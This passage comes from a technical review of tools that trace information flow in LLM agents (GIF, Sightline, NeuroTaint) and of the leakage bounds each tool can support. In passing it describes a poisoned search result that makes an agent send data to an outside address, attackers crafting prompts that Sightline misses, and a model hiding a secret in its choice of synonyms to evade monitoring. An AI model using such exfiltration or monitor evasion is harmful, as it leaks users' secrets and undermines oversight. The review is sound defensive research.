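Low scores can mislead even more. Suppose a user tells a model to search for the clinic only if the locker code is at least 12. With code 5, the model almost certainly won't search, and slightly changing the embedding of "5" makes no difference, so the score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero with code 13, where the model almost certainly will search. An attacker who sees whether the search takes place still learns 1 bit by the min-entropy measure. Averaging the scores over all sixteen codes wouldn't reveal this leak, because the leak comes from the difference between runs with different codes.

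This limits one of GIF's most attractive results. An agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that included a neighbour's name but left out a home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, while an attention-based method attributed 9% of the influence to it. Štorek and colleagues describe this as certifying zero flow. For that address and that prompt, a score of zero is good evidence that small changes to the address wouldn't have altered the comment. It doesn't show that the agent would have left out a different address, such as that of a well-known building.

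### Sightline's routing bound

Xu and colleagues took another approach, based on attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. The influence of position s on position t through one attention head (one of many units that do this in parallel) is limited by the attention weight a between them:

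```
size of the effect of s on t  ≤  a(t, s) · c(t, s)
```

The factor c depends on the head's other internal numbers. Xu and colleagues extend this limit through all the layers by summing over every route information could take from an input to the output. If no attention route connects them, a small change to the input has no first-order effect on the output. They check this in Lean, and combine it with GIF's theorem to show that the local flow is also zero.

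In practice, a model gives at least a little attention to nearly everything in its context, so the case of zero attention rarely applies. A very small amount of attention does not show that an input is harmless. Xu and colleagues construct an example in which a head gives an input only two billionths of its attention, yet changing the input reverses the output. A head can also attend heavily to an input without using it.

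The tool, Sightline, therefore learns from examples. It records how strongly each head attends to each input, which gives 3,456 numbers per input for the model Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier then predicts whether the input reached the output. Three language models supplied the correct answers by discussing each case. An input counted as reaching the output if the output "visibly reflects" it or a decision based on it.

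### A calibrated miss rate

Sightline's guarantee comes from the way it sets its threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of related repositories. From each group, the researchers pick one input that reached the output, and they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these inputs' scores. If a new group resembles the others, the score of an input chosen from it in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The probability that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

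Any scoring method can use this procedure and achieve the same miss rate, so the useful comparison is how many unnecessary labels each method removes. The figures below are percentages, with thresholds set to miss 1% of real flows:

| Model | Sightline | Best other method | GIF, in its better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5 | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6 | 37.7 | 1.3 |
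| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9 | 26.8 | 12.1 |

GIF does badly because its scores fall towards zero when a model is confident, as in the clinic example. Qwen3-8B puts more than 99% of the probability on one token in about a fifth of its outputs. To avoid missing these cases, GIF needs a threshold so low that it keeps almost every label. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GIF, since Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of it and tested it on a task it wasn't designed for.

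Sightline also found all 476 flows in which the researchers had planted a unique value that later appeared in the output. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call and can use an open model to analyse calls to a closed one with about the same accuracy. On AgentDojo, with a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy using the remaining labels blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out attacks. With only 34 calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

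The miss rate is an average, and it can be higher in difficult cases. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold to miss 5% of all flows through Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each confidence level corrects this. Attackers are harder to handle because the guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker who writes part of the prompt can look for unusual ones. A hostile model could also hide the locker code in its choice of synonyms, which the three labelling models would probably not count as a flow.

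### Replacing the source

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run to find which sources influenced each sensitive tool call. It first looks for text copied or paraphrased from a source. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

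NeuroTaint can catch influence that leaves no text behind. In one example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent does so, and it would have had no reason to contact that address without the search result. NeuroTaint also tracks sources across sessions, so it can connect a report to a document the agent saved several days earlier.

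Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. The corresponding figures for FIDES were 54.0% and 50.5%. This comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence, because FIDES is designed to block risky calls rather than to explain afterwards what caused them. Of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed, ten involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse, and three involved influence on a decision.

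Replacing a source resembles the test for noninterference, which also compares what happens with different data. But NeuroTaint tries only one replacement, and it has the judging model predict the result instead of rerunning the agent. The judging model generates the confidence score itself, and Cai and colleagues say the score isn't a calibrated probability. A single replacement can easily miss an influence. With code 5, the agent doesn't search for the clinic, and it wouldn't search with neutral text either, so the test would find no influence. Xu and colleagues found 84 real flows in which one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it. They also prove that if a prompt contains two interchangeable copies of the same information, removing either one alone has no effect.

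For a small secret, an analyst can run this test in full by giving the model the same conversation with each of the sixteen codes and recording the probability of a search each time. If the probability is 2% for codes below 12 and 97% for the others, the largest entries in the two columns of the channel table are 0.98 and 0.97. The min-capacity is then log2 1.95, or 0.96 bits. Unlike a GIF score, this measures leakage about the code, but only for that conversation, because a different web page in the context could change all sixteen probabilities.

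### Which results can go into a leakage bound

To calculate a limit for a whole agent, an analyst needs a figure for the language model that covers every secret and every prompt an attacker could cause:

| Method | What it contributes to a limit on leakage |
|---|---|
| Keeping the secret out of the planner model's context | 0 bits through the planner model's replies |
| Restricting the answer to m fixed options | At most log2 m bits |
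| Generating the reply again without some of n messages | At most n bits about the dropped messages |
| Labelling every reply | 0 bits if the policy blocks every visible use of the reply, and otherwise no limit |
| GIF | No limit, but a ranking of suspicious text |
| Sightline | A miss rate for calls similar to those already tested |
| NeuroTaint | No limit, but a list of suspicious actions to review |

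The first three figures cover only the content of replies, so the analyst has to count errors and timing separately. If the agent sends free text to an outsider, the only general limit on the leak comes from the length of the text. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 3,400 bits, so this limit is far too high to protect a password or a key.

Converting Sightline's miss rate into bits requires strong assumptions. Suppose it misses the flow from a secret in 1% of runs, each miss reveals the whole secret, and the label checks prevent any leak in the other runs. The attacker's chance of guessing the locker code then rises from 6.25% to 7.2%, a leak of 0.20 bits. For a 128-bit encryption key, the chance rises from almost nothing to 1%, a leak of 121 bits. A miss rate that seems acceptable for a locker code would therefore be disastrous for a key. An attacker who can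 find the calls that Sightline misses could also succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

GIF and NeuroTaint are more useful for deciding what to investigate. An operator could use their results to choose which replies a person should check, or which steps to redesign so that the planner model never sees the secret. Turning a GIF score into a charge against a leakage budget would require testing it against what attackers can infer, as OCELOT did for its charges, and the result would still be an estimate.
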